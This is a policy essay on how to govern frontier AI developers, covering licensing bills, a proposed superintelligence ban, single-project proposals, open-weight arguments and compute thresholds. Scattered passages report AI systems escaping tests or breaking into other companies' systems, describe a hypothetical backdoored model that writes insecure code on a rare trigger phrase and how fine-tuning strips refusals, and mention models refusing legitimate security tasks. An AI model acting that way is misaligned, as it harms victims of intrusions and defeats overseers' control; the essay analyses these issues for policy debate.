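Correlation therefore weakens the case for a small field without destroying it. Licensing may even increase the correlation, because a regulator that gives every developer the same test gives them all the same blind spot. The figures for 0.2% matter more for policy. Fifty developers who were each ten times as careful would be about as safe as five of the original sort, so a rule that made everyone more careful could do as much as one that cut their number. Supporters of licensing would answer that a licence can do both. (The formula also treats p as fixed, though competition may push it up as n grows.)

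The curse is mainly an argument about who decides on a release, and only indirectly about how many companies train models. If fifty developers all needed one regulator's approval before releasing anything, no optimist among them could go ahead alone. The regulator could still be wrong, but there would be one judgement instead of fifty. Mandatory approval could therefore deal with releases even with many developers, but it does not address what goes wrong before a developer applies, such as an agent escaping during a test or the theft of weights. The case for limiting the number of developers is strongest for these earlier failures, because each additional developer is another place where they can happen.

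Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also describe the reverse problem, in which any one of several parties can block a good action by misjudging it. Suppose a safe model has to pass three independent reviews, and each wrongly rejects safe models one time in ten. About 27% of safe models would then fail at least one review.

### Licence proposals from 2023 to 2025

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make for AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He said he didn't want to slow down small startups or open-source projects. Later that month Microsoft also backed licences for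 the most capable models. Three years later it helped to organise the industry's letter in defence of open weights.

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues described what a licence might involve in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and the capabilities spread quickly through copying, theft and open release.

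The paper described two points at which a government could require a licence. A deployment licence covers the model. Before release, the developer assesses the model's risks and lets outside experts examine it, and the regulator grants the licence if the model meets the standard. The developer must then keep monitoring how people use it. A development licence covers the company, which must show adequate security and risk management before it trains the model. The paper warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and it reserved licences for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that lighter rules could not handle.

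Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired the May hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a short framework for an AI law in September 2023. They proposed that an independent oversight body license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks and data, and report incidents. The body could audit licence holders.

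Altman gave a different answer when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be for America, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's wording invited that answer, but a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman had proposed one two years earlier. By September 2026 he was again among the industry leaders at odds with President Trump over calls for more government oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though oversight can mean much less than a licence.

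Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to submit them to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that deployed a system without complying would pay $1 million a day. The bill covered systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill-summary site Congress Docket. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calls it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" in Reason's hostile account, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The sponsors would probably accept that description, since they want the government to be able to block deployment.

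### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a permit system for a much larger class of models.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An earlier one-page summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only "match" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and a prosecutor could have argued that some chatbots already did. The bill would bar anyone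 from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligence, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports, so downloading one would also be an offence.

The permit system would apply to "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice the permit threshold to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the permit system would cover models well below the 2026 frontier. The threshold could change, because the secretary in charge would have exclusive authority to update the criteria, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*.

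The bill would halt development of advanced systems as soon as it became law. Development could resume once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. As Stan describes it, the pause has no fixed end date, so a president who was slow to appoint officials would prolong it. After that, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would submit a plan before developing a system and get the department's final approval before deploying it to the public, Roll Call reports. The bill thus combines the development and deployment licences that Anderljung and colleagues had described.

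The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. No company could carry out such an order for a model whose weights were already public, so officials would have good reason to set stricter standards for approving an open-weight model.

Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals not affiliated with a company. Employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit the assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. The sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

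Today's developers might have the most trouble with the provision on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with traits such as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, includes similar traits in the definition of superintelligence itself, among them the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. But Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. OpenAI's models have already broken into other people's systems, so a literal ban on such traits could stop much of current frontier development, regardless of who held a charter. Companies could continue under supervision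 if officials only had to watch for these traits.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who was speaking for himself. He thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement, along with export controls, an aim of US policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

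The two versions of the bill (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*) were still in committee in November. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda. But President Trump opposes sweeping federal oversight of AI, so supporters would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

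Sanders and Casar are not really arguing for a small field. The press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Sanders objecting to "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" who write their own rules, and neither it nor the one-page summary mentions a limit on the number of charters. The department could grant fifty. The field would shrink if few companies could meet the conditions, or if officials refused to charter more than they could supervise. (Critics say the firms already ahead would find the conditions easiest to meet.)

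Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act shows even more clearly that licensing need not limit the field to a few developers. She published it on 1 October as a framework and has not introduced it as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter the smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Jayapal would also forbid a company to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, because she wants to break the hold of the big technology firms. Her model is the national bank. Federal examiners inspect all of the hundreds of national banks in the United States, so a regulator can cope with hundreds of licence holders once it has an established method of examining them, but nobody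 yet has such a method for frontier AI.

### One project instead of several

Some people think even five developers are too many. In May 2023, a few days after his testimony, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. One option they suggested was for major governments to set up a project that many existing efforts would join.

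Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) turned this kind of idea into a proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The member states would jointly support one highly secure institution, the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Developers of narrower systems could continue their work, and the consortium would distribute the benefits of its own work fairly. The paper sets aside the moratorium's political feasibility and the laws needed to enforce it, which are most of the difficulty.

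In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028, arguing that no startup could protect a superintelligence from Chinese spies or handle it safely. He thought the labs might work for the government as defence contractors do, with their leading researchers together at a secure site, but he didn't expect outright nationalisation. He was partly forecasting and partly recommending. He wanted the government project to keep America ahead of China, whereas the MAGIC proposal would end the race. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are still training frontier models separately.

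The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 included the idea, but only as an option to study. In the text on congress.wiki, the Energy Department's programme must develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar asked how governments should design an international AGI project if they decided to have one. They recommended looking at Intelsat, through which the United States and its partners built a global satellite network from the 1960s, because AGI would have mainly commercial uses and Intelsat's members had successfully shared a commercial system.

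In the illustrative figures, which assume independent errors, the risk falls from 64% with 50 developers to 10% with five and 2% with one, so most of the reduction comes from the cut to five. A single project would also have no rival to notice its mistakes, and the main objection to it is that it would give the people in charge enormous power.

### The comparison with nuclear licensing

Advocates of strict control often compare AI with nuclear technology, but some mean weapons and others mean power stations. Sanders and Casar liken their prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, praised Jayapal's framework and said that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to meet public terms before doing business, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public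 Charter*. Governments forbid private companies to own nuclear weapons but license them to run reactors, so the weapons comparison supports a ban, while the power station comparison supports licensing.

The United States has tried both a single project and licensed developers in nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly, and the 1954 act that replaced it let private companies own and run reactors under licence. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it. The Sanders-Casar bill has much the same sequence, with a development plan followed by deployment approval.

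The comparison between frontier AI and nuclear technology is strongest for the physical equipment. Enriching uranium takes large plants, and training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Few organisations have either, and a large facility is hard to hide. In both industries an accident could also harm many people who never agreed to the risk and whom the operator could not compensate, which is a common reason to require permission in advance.

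The comparison with nuclear licensing works much less well for the product. An inspector can detect stolen uranium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched, and each copy works as well as the first. Uranium enriched for an ordinary power station also can't explode like a bomb, so a regulator can license it and ban weapons-grade uranium, whereas a single AI model might help make both a vaccine and a pathogen.

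Compute is a less stable measure of danger than uranium. The mass of fissile material that a bomb needs depends mostly on physics, while the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls as training methods improve. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would miss a growing number of capable models. A department that lowered the threshold to catch them would have to license more developers.

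Nuclear regulators also know better what to look for. Engineers can calculate how a reactor core will heat up if a pump fails. AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and no test can yet prove that a model is safe. An AI inspector could check a lab's security and procedures but could not vouch for a model as confidently as a nuclear inspector can vouch for a reactor.

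A government that ran the only frontier AI project would have to inspect itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974 after critics had complained that the two jobs conflicted.

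## The case for open and distributed development

Supporters of open and distributed development doubt that any small group, public or private, will catch all its own mistakes or use its position fairly, so they want many people to be able to build, study and run capable models. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wrote that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people who control it.

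Supporters give five main reasons, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest. Outside scrutiny finds faults that a developer misses. A few closed models are single points of failure. Competition lowers prices and spreads the gains, and customers and countries become less dependent on one supplier. Finally, society protects itself better by preparing for harm than by restricting access.

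### Open weights or many developers

"Open" and "distributed" are separate aims. A country could have fifty frontier developers that all keep their weights private, or a single developer that publishes everything. Misha Laskin, who runs the open-model developer Reflection AI, said in March 2026 that there is "nothing fundamentally different between an open and a closed model", according to PC Gamer. A developer can train a model before deciding whether to publish its weights. The five reasons for open and distributed development support the two aims to different degrees.

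| Reason | Many developers, all closed | One developer, open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | As much as each developer permits | Anyone can study the released model, but not the developer |
| No single point of failure | Yes, if the models really differ | Nobody can switch every copy off, but every copy has the same flaws |
| Competition | Developers compete on price and quality | Hosts compete to run the model cheaply, but nobody competes to build a better one |
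| Independence | Customers can change supplier, but any supplier can refuse them | Customers keep their copy, but rely on one developer for the next |
| Resilience | Defenders use strong models on the developers' terms | Defenders use the model on their own terms, and so do attackers |

Someone who cares mostly about prices could be content with many closed labs, while a researcher who wants to look inside a model needs its weights and might not mind if only one developer supplied them.

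### What an outsider can inspect

Nvidia's July letter says that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". When an outsider tests a closed model, the developer can watch the tests, refuse some, or change the model between tests. Someone who has the weights can run as many tests as their hardware allows, in private, and a second researcher can repeat them on an identical copy.

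With the weights, a researcher can also look inside the model while it runs. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. A researcher can record the activations, look for a pattern that tends to accompany false answers, then alter the pattern and see whether the answers change. Researchers can also train the model further on a few harmful examples and measure how quickly it stops refusing dangerous requests. Opponents of open release worry that safeguards can be removed this way, and outsiders can seldom run the experiment freely on a closed model.

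But Amodei's "red herring" point weakens the signatories' comparison with open-source software. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, but fixing a model usually requires more training and testing, and people who downloaded the old version may keep using it.

Outsiders also rarely have an open-weight model's training data, so they often can't find out why it behaves as it does. Suppose a developer trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contained a rare phrase. A tester who didn't know the phrase could test the model for months without triggering the behaviour, and current methods of reading the model's activations can't rule out such a trigger.

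A congressional report of November 2026 on Chinese open-weight models raised a similar worry, that ordinary security evaluations might not detect problems. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found this "a bit handwavy" because it is presumably true of any AI system. He is right that closed models have the same problem, but it still weakens the argument from scrutiny, since publishing weights lets more people search for faults without assuring anyone that they have found them all. According to the report, the delivery company DoorDash said it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which is probably sensible for a company using any model, open or closed.

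### Single points of failure

Huang made the second argument in his July interview, saying that the world becomes much more vulnerable if everything depends on "one single model, one single point of attack", as quoted by The Indian Express. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, when so many machines ran Microsoft Windows that one flaw could expose them all.

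Suppose customers divide equally among n models, and each model fails in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. On average a share p of customers suffers a failure, however many models there are. But the probability that all of them suffer one in the same year is

pⁿ

If each model independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 2% with one model and about three in a billion with five. The chance that at least one of the five fails is still about 10%, as in the earlier calculation that made a small field look safer.

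Whether having more developers makes AI safer depends on how many people a single failure can harm. More models make a general disaster less likely if a failure harms only the customers of the model that fails, as an outage does, but each additional developer adds to the danger if one failure can harm everybody, as a pandemic would. The two sides often seem to have different kinds of failure in mind.

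The models' failures won't be fully independent either, and open weights can add to the problem. According to Uren, Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A flaw in the original could carry over into a product with a different name. The letter's signatories warn only about "a small number of closed models", but a few very popular open models could also expose their users to shared flaws.

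### Prices and independence

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to it, subject to the developer's terms. These companies then compete, and the price tends to fall towards the cost of running the model. The signatories expect this competition to extend to chips, cloud services and applications. They advise organisations to save frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and to use cheaper, specialised models for everything else.

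American companies already do this. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in American requests through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren also cites the congressional report's finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. A cheaper model loses part of that advantage if it needs more tokens to finish a task. The comparison is also between different models from different countries, so it doesn't show how much of the price gap is due to openness.

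Hosts can charge little partly because they didn't pay for the training. The developer has to recover that money another way or have a sponsor who profits elsewhere. Huang openly acknowledged Nvidia's interest in July, saying "Free AI should be great for chips".

Distillation also helps smaller developers keep up. The signatories call it a widely used technique and want lawmakers to deal separately with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Amodei wants action against large-scale distillation, and Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. But if Masnick is right about how much distillation matters, open developers depend partly on the closed labs' spending and would advance more slowly without those labs.

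The argument from independence depends less on price. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house and adapt the model, and no supplier can withdraw it. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". During the July attack, American closed models refused Hugging Face's requests, so the company switched to the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which it ran locally.

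Independence is harder for a country to obtain. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy of Kimi in Ohio, but a country that trains no strong models has to wait for whatever a foreign laboratory releases next. The congressional report describes global dependence on Chinese models as a deliberate Chinese strategy. It recommends building an American open-weight ecosystem, which Uren considers a great idea. A bill advancing in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

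The letter's signatories ask lawmakers for more access to compute for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". The first two would help new developers whether or not they published their weights. The third does not specify when a restriction would stop being premature. The signatories concede that modified versions of an open model are "difficult to trace or reverse", yet they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A government that waits until an irreversible harm has been demonstrated will act too late to prevent it.

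### Resilience instead of restriction

Supporters of openness answer that restrictions wouldn't prevent the harm either. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He predicted that strict licensing and surveillance would either be ineffective or concentrate power in unsustainable ways. He wanted to preserve society's ability to defend itself.

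Narayanan and Kapoor have developed this case most fully. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including chip export controls, licences and bans on open weights. Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, which includes preparing for it in advance as well as responding afterward.

Supporters of open development argue first that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. To keep the rule effective, a government would have to watch more and more people. If it relied on restriction alone, one theft or leak of model weights could leave society without a second defence.

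The two authors returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They estimated that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so a few months is all that nonproliferation can buy. They would spend the effort on measures that work wherever an attack comes from:

- For cybersecurity, they want AI-assisted tests of the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for experts who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry.
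- For biological weapons, they want better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, tighter tracking of dangerous substances, and trusted experts who try to get past these controls and report the gaps.

Most people who favour licensing would support these measures too, but they dispute whether the measures are enough. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have invested little in resilience, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies quickly. This is a serious problem for their position, because if a government is too disorganised to protect its hospitals, opening access to stronger models leaves those hospitals exposed. They reply that such a government would be even worse off when its restrictions failed. They accept that limiting access may help in the short run, though a delay of a few months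 is worth more if someone uses it to strengthen defences.

They also object to licences on political principle. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that AI may cause a catastrophe. An advocate of licensing could answer that the people a released model might harm haven't agreed to the risk either.

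Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups. They think three of them, which include early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever happens. Their most important concession is that the fourth, which includes promoting competition through open releases, "might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI", though it would help if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They recommend pursuing these last policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is especially difficult with open weights, because a government that stops further releases still can't recall the models already released.

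### Supporters who want different things

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also wants to strengthen defences, but he takes the danger of superintelligence more seriously. He calls his approach d/acc, short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, without handing more power to a central authority.

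In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) criticises people who want to decentralise technology but give too little attention to defence. He argues that if attacking is easier than defending, spreading power widely leads either to a constant risk of catastrophe or to someone offering to protect everybody and staying in charge permanently. The second outcome is the concentration of power that supporters of decentralisation fear.

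Buterin found most compelling the objection that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before anyone had built the defences. He would begin with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. One version would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that stopped the hardware from running unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every device or none, so the bodies couldn't favour one company, though they would hold considerable power themselves.

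Jensen Huang told Axios, in *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, that policymakers shouldn't restrict AI on the basis of scenarios that haven't materialised. Sacks worries more about losing to China, and complains that American models refuse security tasks that Chinese models perform. His case for fewer restrictions would be weaker if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their models.

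LeCun's old fear that a few companies would control AI doesn't depend on China, and neither does Mozilla's. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, said in a panel discussion that most AI development happens in big companies whose incentives aren't designed to serve humanity, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open source software started in academic circles and AI is not different*. He wanted academic researchers to do more of the practical work. Hugging Face shares the commitment to openness and has a business reason for it, because people use its site to share models.

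### Meta's changes of policy

In little more than two years, Meta has supported open release, backed away from it and partly returned to it. In July 2024, Zuckerberg's *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* announced Llama 3.1 405B and called it the first frontier-level open source AI model, though many critics said its terms didn't meet the strict definition of open source. Zuckerberg argued that openness would prevent power from being concentrated in a small number of companies.

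He also argued that it would be safe, because governments and large institutions would have more compute than criminals and could use similar models to keep them in check. His argument therefore relied on compute staying unequally distributed even as models spread widely. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use such models to hold on to power.

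A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg was more cautious. He wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and he warned that AI could become a force for "replacing large swaths of society", as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta also had a commercial reason to reconsider, since its Llama 4 models had disappointed users that spring. By December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Sing Tao Headline's *Meta新AI模型传「闭源」 朱克伯格亲自指挥 训练工具包括通义千问* (2025), managers had told some staff to stop discussing open source in public, and the next model was likely to be closed. The team building it was using open-weight models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to train it.

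The first Muse models were closed. On 10 August 2026, days after news that a Meta model had hacked another company, Zuckerberg published Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He called for a "balance of power" in which everyone has superintelligence. He wrote that if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now.

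The example works because a trial has two sides, and better lawyers on each side can cancel each other out, whereas one pathogen doesn't cancel another. Zuckerberg asks for humility about biological risk, proposes controls on dangerous materials, and says Meta should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". The July letter, which Meta had signed, reflects the same willingness to wait for harm. Zuckerberg also does not want equal access for everyone, since he supports chip export controls against foreign rivals and expects defenders to have more advanced models in some cases.

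Zuckerberg promised only to "resume releasing some open source models". The same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, after extra safety training that was added because users can modify an open model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta also gave its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. But its highest-scoring model in late 2026, Muse Wonder Full, is closed.

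Meta has mostly been open when that suited its competitive position, and the models it now opens are not its best. This weakens the argument that open weights make businesses independent, because a business that builds on them can keep today's model but has no guarantee of getting the next one. It doesn't refute Zuckerberg's arguments, since their merits don't depend on who makes them. A public developer could promise from the start to publish every model, as the Swiss consortium did with its own, but no public project has yet trained a model at the frontier.

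## The case for testing the largest developers without limiting their number

In July 2026 Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, helped introduce a federal AI safety bill. He said it covered only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would let anyone build a frontier model on the same terms as existing developers. All of them would have to open their work to inspection, and the government could stop a model that looked catastrophically dangerous.

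People who favour this approach agree with supporters of licensing that one careless developer can harm everybody, and with supporters of open development that officials shouldn't choose which companies compete. Their proposals differ in which developers they cover, who does the testing and what the government can do about a bad result. How well they protect people depends mostly on those details.

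### Amodei's three measures

In his July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei proposes three measures to guard against dangers, chiefly authoritarian governments having the strongest AI and people misusing capable models. He also worries about serious alignment problems, in which models pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

He wants to end sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This would limit a rival country, but an American startup could still buy as many chips as it could afford. He also wants to deter large-scale distillation, with China in mind. A law against it could easily affect American developers as well, since they also train on other models' outputs.

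Mandatory testing is the only measure in Amodei's post that would apply to developers regardless of country. He wants models tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, but would exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. The post does not propose a cap on the number of developers, although its chip and distillation measures would hold Chinese developers back.

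Amodei writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so "even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons, because they threaten China as well. But he would be asking Beijing to accept safety tests promoted by a country that was openly trying to keep it behind. Beijing might still agree, since the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties with the United States while the United States was restricting technology exports to it. But his other two measures make global testing harder to achieve.

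### How a threshold works

A testing law needs a way to tell which developers it covers before anyone has tested their models. Most proposals combine training compute, which stands in for how dangerous a model might be, with a measure of money, which stands in for how much regulation a developer can bear. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, covers a developer if

C > 10²⁵ FLOP, and either R > $500 million or S > $1 billion

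where C is the compute used to train a model, R is the developer's yearly revenue from AI, and S is its yearly spending on AI research and development.

A developer can meet the condition through either revenue or research spending, so a laboratory that sells nothing but spends $2 billion a year on research still meets it. If the rule required both, that laboratory would be exempt, however capable its model.

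Thresholds also go out of date. In July 2025 Anthropic had floated a revenue cutoff of about $100 million, a fifth of the later figure. Compute thresholds may instead need to fall over time, because training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for some dangerous capability halved every year (a rate chosen only for illustration), one that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would take 10²⁵ after about three years and four months. Distillation can shorten this time further.

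Anthropic's framework acknowledges the problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. But a regulator would have to test some models below the threshold to find out which ones exceed it, so smaller developers' models would still need at least a cheap test.

### Rules in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by attacking it as a hostile user would), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the compute, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic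 risk.

Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence don't have to write the technical documentation that the act otherwise requires, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This exemption doesn't apply to models that carry systemic risk, so Europe treats open and closed models in that category alike. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve models in advance.

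California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. Developers above that threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal bill, published by the office of its Democratic co-author, Rep. Trahan, groups Illinois'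 SB 315 with these two laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

| Rule or proposal | Compute above | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | No condition |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
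| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | Yearly, more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |

The tenfold gap in compute could decide whether a law covers the best open-weight models. A model with an architecture like Kimi K3.1 Pro's passes 10²⁵ operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens, but it would need about 160 trillion to pass 10²⁶, unless long reinforcement learning supplied the remaining compute. The European rules could therefore apply to such a model even if the American ones did not.

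### Voluntary promises and the FRONTIER Act

Congress hasn't yet passed a federal law of this kind. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no court can make a company follow its auditor's advice, and the Associated Press reported it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. On 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation, so at least one signatory has asked for more than the accord provides.

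The most detailed bill is H.R. 9925, which Franklin was defending. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four others, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, imposes some duties on every developer above 10²⁶ operations and adds more as the developer grows.

Developers of any size would publish a report with each frontier model they released, covering its intended uses and the results of any risk assessments. They would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model. Large developers would register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organisation,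 licensed by the department, to report at least every six months.

An auditor checks whether the company kept its own promises, which it could do perfectly even if its plan were poor. The verifier judges whether the plan is good enough, which the bill defines as making the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to make that comparison, so two competent verifiers could disagree about whether the same laboratory passed.

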